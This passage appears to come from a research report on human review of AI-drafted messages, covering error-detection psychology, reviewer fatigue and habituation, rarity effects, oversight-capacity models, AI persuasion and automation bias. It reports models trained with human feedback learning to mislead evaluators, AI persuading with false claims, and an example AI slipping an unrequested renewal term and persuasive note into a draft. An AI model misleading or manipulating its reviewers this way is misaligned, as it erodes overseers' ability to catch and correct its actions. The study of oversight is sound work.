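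A wrong word is also harder to notice when it suits the scene. Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. Büttner's table shows that, depending on the wording, 73% to 93% noticed the problem when the accident was a bicycle crash, but only 26% to 46% did when it was a plane crash, which more readily brings burials to mind.

When another of their experiments replaced "survivors" with words such as "injured", the share of readers who noticed fell from 60% to 17.5%. "Survivors" means people who are alive, whereas "injured" only implies that they are, and readers seem less likely to check what a word implies than what it states.

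Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, found that people caught more altered questions when the typeface was hard to read. This suggests that an easily read message gives its reader less reason to slow down. A hard-to-read typeface is a poor solution, though, because people also answered fewer unaltered questions correctly.

### Misspellings, doubled words and gaps

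A proofreader can spot a misspelling such as "trcak" without reading the sentence around it, but has to follow the meaning to find "trial" in place of "trail". In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability* (2014), Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues tracked the eyes of proofreaders looking for both kinds of error. The proofreaders became more sensitive to how predictable a word was from its context than they were in ordinary reading, but only when the errors were real words. A person can therefore check a message's spelling thoroughly without checking what it commits anyone to.

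An extra term is normally spelled correctly and fits the grammar, so a proofreader sees none of the usual signs of an error. A typo or missing word nearby may make the term even harder to notice, since there is some evidence that such slips distract readers from errors of meaning in the same sentence. A reviewer who corrects a misspelling may also feel that they have finished checking the draft.

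Psychologists have also tested added and missing words directly, though only one word at a time. In *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018) tracked the eye movements of 51 students as they read sentences on a screen. After each of 36 test sentences, the students said whether anything was wrong with it.

| Version of the sentence | Students who reported an error |
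|---|---|
| Repeated noun ("off the swing swing") | 90% |
| Missing "the" ("off swing") | 67.5% |
| Repeated "the" ("off the the swing") | 46% |
| No error ("off the swing") | 3% |

The students found the missing "the" more often than the repeated one, so omissions are not always harder to see than additions. Even when their eyes landed on both copies of "the", they reported the repetition only 66% of the time. Staub and colleagues propose that readers unconsciously attribute the error to their own eye movements. The eyes often skip a word as short as "the" or land on it after the reader has already recognised it, so eye movements could easily make the word seem missing or repeated. This is much less likely with a longer word such as "swing".

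A reader who misses a wording error may not sense that anything is wrong. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews eye-tracking experiments and reports that missed errors generally leave no trace in the reader's eye movements. *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading* (Staub, McMurray and Wickett, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for errors in small grammatical words.

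Errors of meaning may be different, because readers who miss one seem to sense that something is wrong. In Beucler and colleagues' third experiment, participants who had missed a close substitute in a hurried test were 74% confident in their answer on average, compared with 89% when they had correctly answered a sound question. But someone who is 74% sure that a routine email is fine will probably still approve it.

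None of this shows how often people notice that a whole term is missing. Any word in an added term might make the reader ask where it came from, but a missing term leaves no words to question, as with the oxycodone prescription that had lost "as needed".

Additions and omissions also require opposite checks. A reviewer finds an addition by looking for each phrase of the draft in the request, and an omission by looking for each item of the request in the draft.

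### Lawyers looking for problems

Earlier research cited by Speckmann and Unkelbach found that expertise reduces the Moses illusion, so lawyers might do better with contracts. The best-known test comes from LawGeex, which sold contract-review software. In its 2018 report, *Comparing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence to Human Lawyers in the Review of Standard Business Contracts*, 20 American lawyers looked for legal issues in five non-disclosure agreements. They averaged 85% accuracy and 92 minutes for all five. LawGeex's software scored 94%.

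LawGeex had an obvious interest in the comparison between lawyers and software, but the lawyers' score is still a rough indication of what trained people achieve when their whole task is looking for problems. The lawyers were identifying issues in ordinary agreements, so their score doesn't measure how often reviewers catch planted terms. They also spent about 18 minutes on each agreement, far longer than anyone would spend on a two-line email. There seems to be no published test of lawyers on messages that short.

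### Which addition to the filter order is easier to miss?

The buyer in the filter example asked for one delivery, but the draft added "on your standard terms and renewing quarterly". Most of the experiments on meaning replaced a correct word with a wrong one, but this draft keeps all the correct words and adds others. Any ranking of the two additions is therefore a prediction.

"On your standard terms" is probably easier to miss. It fits an acceptance email as naturally as burials fit a plane crash, and it implies conditions without stating any. The word "your" also presents the terms as already known to both sides. Baker and Wagner describe an experiment by Loftus and Zanni in which people watched a film of a car accident that showed no broken headlight, then answered questions about it. They were more likely to say they had seen a broken headlight if the question mentioned "the broken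 headlight" than if it mentioned "a broken headlight".

"Renewing quarterly" should be easier to notice. It states a frequency, which makes little sense for a single purchase, and it comes at the end of the sentence, where readers tend to expect new information. It also consists of content words, and Staub's students nearly always noticed a repeated noun, although a repeated noun is a much cruder error than a plausible phrase.

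The buyer could still miss the renewal term. The buyer cares most about the quantity, price and date, and all three are correct. If partial matching works for orders as it does for trivia questions, those matches may be enough for the buyer to approve the draft. The renewal also follows "standard terms and", so a quick reader may take it for part of the usual closing. A main clause such as "We would like this order to renew every quarter" would be much harder to overlook.

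The buyer may also notice "on your standard terms" and still approve it, because most orders contain something similar and the terms are in another document.

### A short message with a long contract behind it

A contract can adopt the terms of another document by mentioning it, which lawyers call *incorporation by reference*. Those terms can then bind a party who has never opened the document. The detailed rules vary between legal systems and often depend on whether the party had reasonable notice of the terms.

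In *Thompson v London, Midland and Scottish Railway*, an English case from 1930, the front of a cheap excursion ticket referred the passenger to the back, and the back referred to the conditions in the company's timetables. The condition that excluded the railway's liability for injuries was in a timetable that cost sixpence, about a fifth of the fare. Mrs Thompson, who could not read, was injured as she got off the train. The Court of Appeal held that the condition still applied to her.

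The buyer of the filters would have a weaker excuse than Mrs Thompson, because the buyer's own message accepts the supplier's terms, whereas in her case the reference to the terms was on the railway's ticket. The buyer would struggle to complain later that nobody had pointed the terms out.

The draft is only 21 words long and contains a handful of items, so a reviewer can compare every item with the request in well under a minute. But the reviewer still has to make that comparison, because readers can miss an error even in a short text. People who had been warned, had plenty of time and knew the answer still missed the error in the 12-word question about Moses about half the time or more.

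The reviewer may also be approving much more text than the screen shows. If the supplier's standard terms run to 20 pages, approving the 21-word email means accepting those 20 pages as well. To read them, the buyer would first have to find and open them, which only one or two in every 1,000 software shoppers did.

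## How do time pressure, repetition and rarity change the error rate?

Time pressure, repetition and rarity can each let more bad drafts through. A deadline leaves less time to read, repetition reduces the reviewer's attention, and rarity makes a reviewer want stronger evidence before objecting. For example, a buyer who could compare a 21-word draft with the request in under a minute may have only ten seconds for it. The draft may also be the eightieth of the day, or the first bad one in six months.

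Psychologists describe such changes with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a catch rate mixes together. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells bad items from good ones. Its usual measure, d′ ("d prime"), is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Tossing a coin gives a d′ of 0, and a reviewer who rejects 80% of bad drafts and 10% of good ones has a d′ of about 2.1. The *criterion* is the amount of evidence a person wants before calling an item bad. A reviewer who raises it rejects fewer drafts of both kinds, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate fall together while d′ stays the same.

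### Reading against a deadline

People gather evidence as they read, so those with less time decide with less evidence. This *speed–accuracy trade-off* increases errors most when the evidence takes a long time to find. Ten seconds may be enough to read "renewing quarterly", but not to open the supplier's standard terms.

Time pressure raised the error rate modestly in an experiment on phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to get readers to click a link or give away personal details. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 university students and staff to judge 36 emails, half genuine and half phishing. Some participants had five minutes for the whole set, or about eight seconds per email. The others worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes.

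The average d′ was 1.00 with the time limit and 1.19 without it. Someone equally prone to both kinds of error would judge 69% of the emails correctly with the limit and 72% without it. The limit explained about 3% of the variation in scores (η² = .03). Jones and colleagues call the effect "relatively small" and say they cannot know what a tighter limit would do.

Most of the errors would have remained without the deadline. Across both groups, people judged 68% of the emails correctly, and only one of the 224 participants caught all 18 fraudulent ones. Most people misjudged three of the phishing emails, which used the logos and layout of FedEx, Amazon and PayPal. The participants knew they were looking for fraud, so they may have done better than they would in their own inboxes.

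Fraud researchers often say that haste makes people easier to deceive because they switch from careful reading to rules of thumb, such as trusting a familiar logo. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, reviewed 17 studies and found broad agreement that people who rely on these rules fall for fraud more often. But only three of the 17 gave data on the direct link, so the explanation has less support than the agreement suggests.

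A deadline may increase errors more when the warning signs are faint. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, gave 170 people recruited through the Chinese messaging service WeChat a set of genuine and fraudulent scenarios. Some of the frauds promised an unexpected gain, while others threatened a loss that the victim could avoid by acting. Half the participants answered in their own time. The other half had a time limit on each item, which was the first group's average time rounded up (for example, from 36 seconds to 40).

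Even this mild limit lowered the total d′ from 2.49 to 1.70. These totals seem to add the scores for the two types of fraud, so they are not on the same scale as the scores in the email experiment. The limit explained 4.5% of the variation, again a small share. It made people significantly worse at detecting the loss-avoiding frauds, but not the profit-seeking ones.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that an offer of unexpected money is a strong clue that people recognise at once, while a threatened loss takes longer to assess and also provokes a quick reaction. They did not test this explanation, and each participant saw only four fraudulent items of each type. The researchers used the answering times of the group without a time limit to set the limits for the other group. The group without a limit must therefore have gone first, so assignment to the groups may not have been random. In the paper,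 a rating of 4 means "credible" in the instructions but counts as a judgment of fraud in the scoring. The d′ scores are positive, so this is probably only an error in the write-up.

Like the loss-avoiding frauds, an extra term has no obvious warning sign. If the time limit mattered because those frauds lacked one, a deadline would reduce a reviewer's chance of noticing "on your standard terms" more than their chance of noticing a promise of free money. None of these experiments tested extra terms.

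A busy reader who can set their own pace may not become worse at detection. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* (Nasser, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), 50 students sorted emails on one screen while routing simulated trains on another. Their detection of phishing did not fall as the number of train lines rose from two to four, but they could slow down on the emails whenever the trains needed attention. Every student also went from the easiest level to the hardest, so practice may have hidden a decline in detection.

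### Deadlines and AI advice

A person short of time can save some by relying on an AI's answer that is already on the screen. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction in view. In each round, they judged half the images against a 10-second countdown.

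The researchers counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. A judgment was correct if it rightly placed the sample above or below 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

| With AI advice | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 percentage points | 27.8 percentage points |
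| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown did not make these reversals more frequent. The errors were larger with the countdown, but each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so chance could explain the difference. The evidence that reliance increased is firmer, because it covers nearly all the AI-assisted judgments and the increase was statistically significant.

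The 7% is a share of all 280 assessments, including those of images on which the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice. With the countdown running, the experts' mean error fell from 15.3 percentage points without the AI to 12.2 with it, so relying on the AI was often sensible even though it caused some new errors. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel time pressure from a large caseload, which may affect them differently from a countdown.

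In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure slightly lowered accuracy and made people worse at deciding when to follow the AI. Other participants in the same experiment, who were under financial pressure, spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but the pressure only weakly affected how well they used that advice.

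*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people deliberated longer when more depended on the result. They still accepted more of the AI's wrong recommendations, though this was a trend rather than a firm result. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check something, and they can spend a long time on a draft without opening the original request.

### Approving the same kind of request again and again

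Habituation can affect a reviewer who has no deadline. It may partly explain why the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell over a session. The longest record of the same people reviewing an AI's work comes from code review.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to open-source projects, where code and reviews are public. They made 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers ordered the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths.

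| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the number of comments fell by 22%. Most of the other reviews contained comments but no verdict, so a low approval rate here does not mean that reviewers rejected most of the code.

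When the researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% did not change.

The obvious rival explanation is that the code improved. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and approving better code more often is good judgment. Yu and colleagues made several checks, none of which settles the matter:

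- **Experience and date.** They modelled each reviewer's approvals using both the number of earlier reviews and the calendar date. Experience predicted approval better than the date did. But both numbers rise together in any one person's history, which makes their effects hard to separate.
- **Size of the changes.** The median size stayed about the same, so reviewers were not approving more because the changes had become shorter. A change can become better without becoming shorter, though.
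- **Code written by people.** In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written changes rose. This is evidence against a general loss of strictness, but it is also what one would expect if only the AI's code had improved.
- **Different agents.** Among people who reviewed the work of more than one agent, approval rose by about 9 or 10 percentage points for each of three agents. It fell for a fourth, for which there was very little data. Similar rises suggest that the reviewers changed, unless the three agents improved at a similar rate.

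The researchers consider the decline in comments the best sign of habituation. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and the researchers argue that someone with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. But the number of comments doesn't measure how closely a reviewer reads, since someone who carefully reads a flawless change may write nothing.

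The median wait between the submission of a change and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time was probably spent in a queue, so it isn't a good measure of reviewers' effort either. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Reviewers approved more and wrote less as they gained experience, as habituation would produce, but the study cannot show that they caught a smaller share of the faults.

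People also get worse at detecting occasional signals the longer they keep watch, which is called *vigilance decline*. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth conducted research prompted by the work of wartime radar operators and found a clear drop in detection within the first half hour. A break can help because the decline depends on time spent watching, but a habit of approving a familiar request may persist overnight.

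Inattention may be one reason reviewers miss rare problems. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to attention drifting from the task. A reviewer whose attention has drifted can look at a draft and approve it without taking in what it says.

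### When bad items are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked participants to search displays that somewhat resembled airport baggage scans. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found the effect with driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

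People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but the number missed can still fall. In 1,000 displays, missing 7% of 500 targets means 35 misses, and missing 30% of 10 targets means 3. Rare faults therefore do less damage in total, but review removes a smaller proportion of them.

Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 people look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

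| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, they no longer missed rare targets significantly more often than common ones. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that participants had often seen the tool, but only after pressing the key for "no tool" out of habit. A reviewer could likewise notice "renewing quarterly" just after approving the email, too late to stop it. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people still frequently missed some types of rare target when they could correct their answers, so hasty key presses are only part of the explanation.

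*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis of this research, combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares a condition in which targets were rare with one in which they appeared about half the time. Rarity had a large effect on the criterion (a standardised difference of −1.80), meaning that people wanted more evidence before reporting a target. It had no consistent effect on sensitivity, which is their ability to tell targets from other items.

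The earlier reviewer checked 1,000 drafts, 20 of them bad, with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Suppose such a shift raises this reviewer's criterion by one standard deviation, an amount chosen for illustration, while d′ stays at 2.1.

| | Original criterion | Higher criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 44% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 1.1% |
| Bad drafts approved | 4 | about 11 |
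| Good drafts rejected | 98 | about 11 |
| Total errors | 102 | about 22 |

The reviewer now makes far fewer errors overall but approves almost three times as many bad drafts. That is a reasonable trade if the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. With these numbers, the higher criterion does more harm than good once approving a bad draft is more than about 12 times as bad as rejecting a good one. An unwanted recurring order could easily be that much worse, since a wrongly rejected email may take only a minute to approve again.

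The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, which the estimate of −1.80 may overstate. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals publish striking results more readily than weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the more likely reason. They also had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons because they lacked the data.

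Expertise did not reliably reduce the effect in that analysis. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical screening, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set that contained many. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology experiment from 2003 in which rarity had no significant effect on accuracy. They also note that radiologists spend far longer on each image than participants in laboratory searches do.

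A particular kind of fault can be much rarer than faults in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Extra terms take many forms, so a reviewer who often sees wrong prices may become good at finding them and still miss the first automatic renewal.

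Slowing people down does not seem to stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce these misses, including one that forced people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had some success with planted items, mainly for the type of target they planted.

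### Does rarity affect readers of text in the same way?

Most of this evidence comes from pictures, where people can miss a target because they never look at it. That is less likely in a two-line email. The rise in the criterion could still affect someone reading the email, because it makes people less ready to object to what they have seen.

Some direct evidence on rarity comes from a simulated office job in which participants each dealt with 300 emails. Harmful emails were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the total than when they were more common. Those emails came from outside attackers, whereas a reviewer of AI drafts is looking for an unrequested phrase in an otherwise useful message.

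Face matching is closer to the reviewer's task in that it also involves comparing two things. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh, Heisick and Warner in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Immediate feedback also made the shift in criterion larger across the visual searches in the synthesis.

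Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues found that as clear examples of a category became rarer, people began to include milder ones. In one experiment, participants who saw fewer unethical research proposals started to reject proposals they would earlier have accepted. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious fault might likewise begin to object to harmless wording.

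It is uncertain which of these effects a reviewer of AI drafts would show, partly because the feedback reviewers receive is so uneven. A buyer who approves the filter order with the renewal in it sees no problem until the next delivery arrives three months later, while a buyer who rejects a good draft sees the delay the same day. This experience would teach the buyer that approving is usually right, which should raise the criterion, as immediate feedback does in the laboratory, but this prediction needs to be tested with real drafts.

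Rarity also can't be the main reason people miss faults in text, because people missed many wrong words in the Moses illusion experiments even though wrong words were common. The same failure of matching would affect a rare extra term, and any effect of rarity would add to it.

### Five reviews a day or five hundred

Asking a person to review more of an AI's actions could make the system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares a coding agent that asks for approval five times a day with one that asks 500 times. The second agent's reviewer checks more of its actions, but may be approving everything by the three-hundredth harmless request.

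Turan turned this idea into a mathematical model. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of a catch has dropped to 50% by the 50th review and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

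Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Automatic rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a chosen threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
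|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing all the actions was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of them. This was a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan says the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The test set was also unusual, because Turan's own labels marked 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which no experiment on human review supports.

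A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows what the result depends on. A restricted AI writes 500 drafts a day, and one of them is bad. The reviewer has a 90% chance of catching it if it is among the first 20 drafts reviewed. After that, the chance falls by one percentage point with each review until it reaches 10% at the 100th, where it stays. An automatic filter ranks the drafts by risk. It puts the bad draft in the top five on 60% of days and in the top 50 on 80% of days. The reviewer sees the selected drafts in random order.

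| Drafts reviewed per day | Chance that the reviewer sees the bad draft | Average chance of catching it if seen | Chance that review stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 50 | 80% | 81% | 65% |
| 500 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

A reviewer who reads five drafts stops the bad one more than twice as often as a reviewer who reads all 500, and one who reads 50 does better still. The advantage of the shorter lists depends on the filter. Reading five is safer than reading 500 here if the filter puts the bad draft in the top five on more than about 22% of days. If it chose five drafts at random, the reviewer would see the bad one on only 1% of days, and reading all 500 would be far safer.

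The shape of the fatigue curve matters just as much. If the reviewer's chance of catching the bad draft never fell below 70%, reading all 500 drafts would stop it on 71% of days, making this the best of the three options. An organisation would need to measure its own reviewers' performance to know which case applies. Turan proposes a study that would fit the curve to data from real people.

The model and the example leave out the effects of rarity and time pressure. Including them would probably make reviewing everything look worse. A reviewer who reads all 500 drafts sees one bad draft in 500, while a reviewer who reads only the top five sees about one in eight and so has more reason to expect a fault. Reading 500 drafts in an eight-hour day also leaves less than a minute for each, even with no breaks.

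## Can a reviewer judge a message that is written to persuade?

A reviewer can find an extra term by comparing the draft with the request, but the comparison helps only if the reviewer still wants what the request asked for. In the filter example, a buyer who reads the AI's note about other enquiries and a locked-in price may notice the quarterly renewal, remember that nobody asked for it, and approve it anyway.

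The note could have this result in three ways. It could convince the buyer that a recurring order is a good idea. It could look so well prepared that the buyer doesn't check it. Or the buyer might have no opinion about renewals and adopt the AI's suggestion.

A reviewer can be right to change their mind. If the supplier is about to raise its prices, a buyer who agrees to the renewal may have learned something useful from the note. Approval after a persuasive note therefore counts as a miss only if the note's claims are false or leave out something important. Most persuasion experiments measure how far people's opinions moved, but not whether the change was justified.

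### Changing what the reviewer believes

AI systems are now better than skilled humans at changing people's opinions by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included elite debaters, each with a semifinal place or better at one of the big international tournaments. For the experiments, these debaters prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

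| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

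A short message has room for only a few claims, which should make it less persuasive than these conversations. Even the restricted AI wrote about 350 words over six or so exchanges, and it could answer objections. The note about the filters makes two claims and can't answer objections, so its effect would probably be smaller, although Hackenburg and colleagues did not test single messages. But if a reviewer rejects a draft and then rejects a second one that makes a new argument, the reviewer is having a conversation with the AI, even if each message is short.

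The participants were poor judges of whether the claims were true. Persuaders who made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to seem dishonest to them (r = 0.05). False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were there to discuss a policy rather than to verify claims, so a reviewer who looks things up might do better.

Most of the AI's persuasive effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This offers little protection to a reviewer, who may approve an email seconds after reading the argument for it.

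The fourth experiment is closer to an approval because it involved real money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is still much easier than committing an employer to a recurring order.

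Brief, covert persuasion is much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 people received a chatbot for everyday use. Some people's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

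The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

Covert persuasion failed partly because 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the policy mentioned. But even for people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. In covert conversations where the policy came up, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

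A note attached to a draft is similar in length to the covert mentions, but in other ways it is closer to the open conversation, because it recommends a particular decision and the reviewer reads it just before deciding. Timing may matter, since among participants who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received it was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the overall figure. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data and warn against treating it as causal.

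People can recognise that a message is meant to persuade them and still be persuaded. Participants rated the open conversation as far more likely to be "trying to persuade" them than a chat about autumn, but the open conversation still changed many of their minds.

Neither experiment tested an AI that had information about its reader's habits and worries from months of drafting their emails. Evidence is mixed on whether such information makes messages more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

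### Polish in place of checking

Good writing has long been some evidence of careful work, because people who worded things carefully had often checked their facts too. An AI can write fluent prose whether or not its facts are right, so polish is now much weaker evidence of accuracy.

Several studies show that evaluators still rely on how an answer is presented. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. *Search Arena* (Miroyan et al., 2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations, including citations that did not directly support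 the attached claims.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked people to evaluate answers from several AI models in three rounds. The evaluators often confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and judged well-written but wrong answers credible.

A two-sentence email can persuade through correct grammar, a suitable tone and a precise figure, even though it is too short to impress by length and rarely lists sources. A phrase such as "as set out in your offer" works like a citation because it suggests that the writer has read the offer. The reviewer can check the reference by opening the offer, but the phrase may make checking seem less necessary.

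Training can make this problem worse. Developers often have people rate a model's outputs, then train the model to produce more of the kinds of output that were rated highly. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 points on programming problems.

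That experiment used models far weaker than today's. Later research supports the general concern in other ways. Oliveira and colleagues describe a shift from plain factual mistakes to errors hidden by fluent wording and plausible citations, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Neither study repeated the 2024 comparison, so the increases of 24 and 18 points can't be applied to current models.

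The tasks in these studies were also harder than checking a short email. Judging an answer about a long story or a program takes work, and an evaluator can avoid much of it by trusting a confident tone. A buyer can compare 40 filters at €18 with the original request in a few seconds, so trusting polished writing saves little effort. Polished writing is more likely to mislead the buyer about something tedious to check, such as whether renewal really fixes the price.

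### Adopting the AI's answer

An AI can sway a decision without offering any argument, as the supposed AI product did in the mammography experiment. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) breaks the results down by the radiologists' experience.

| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
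| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so these differences reflect both the harm from wrong suggestions and any help from right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway even experts, but not how often this happens in an ordinary clinic.

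A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI had wrongly flagged some of the scans as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they could see its flags. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

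The same effect appears with text. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk that the researchers had made either right or badly wrong. Junior trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees' scores barely differed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

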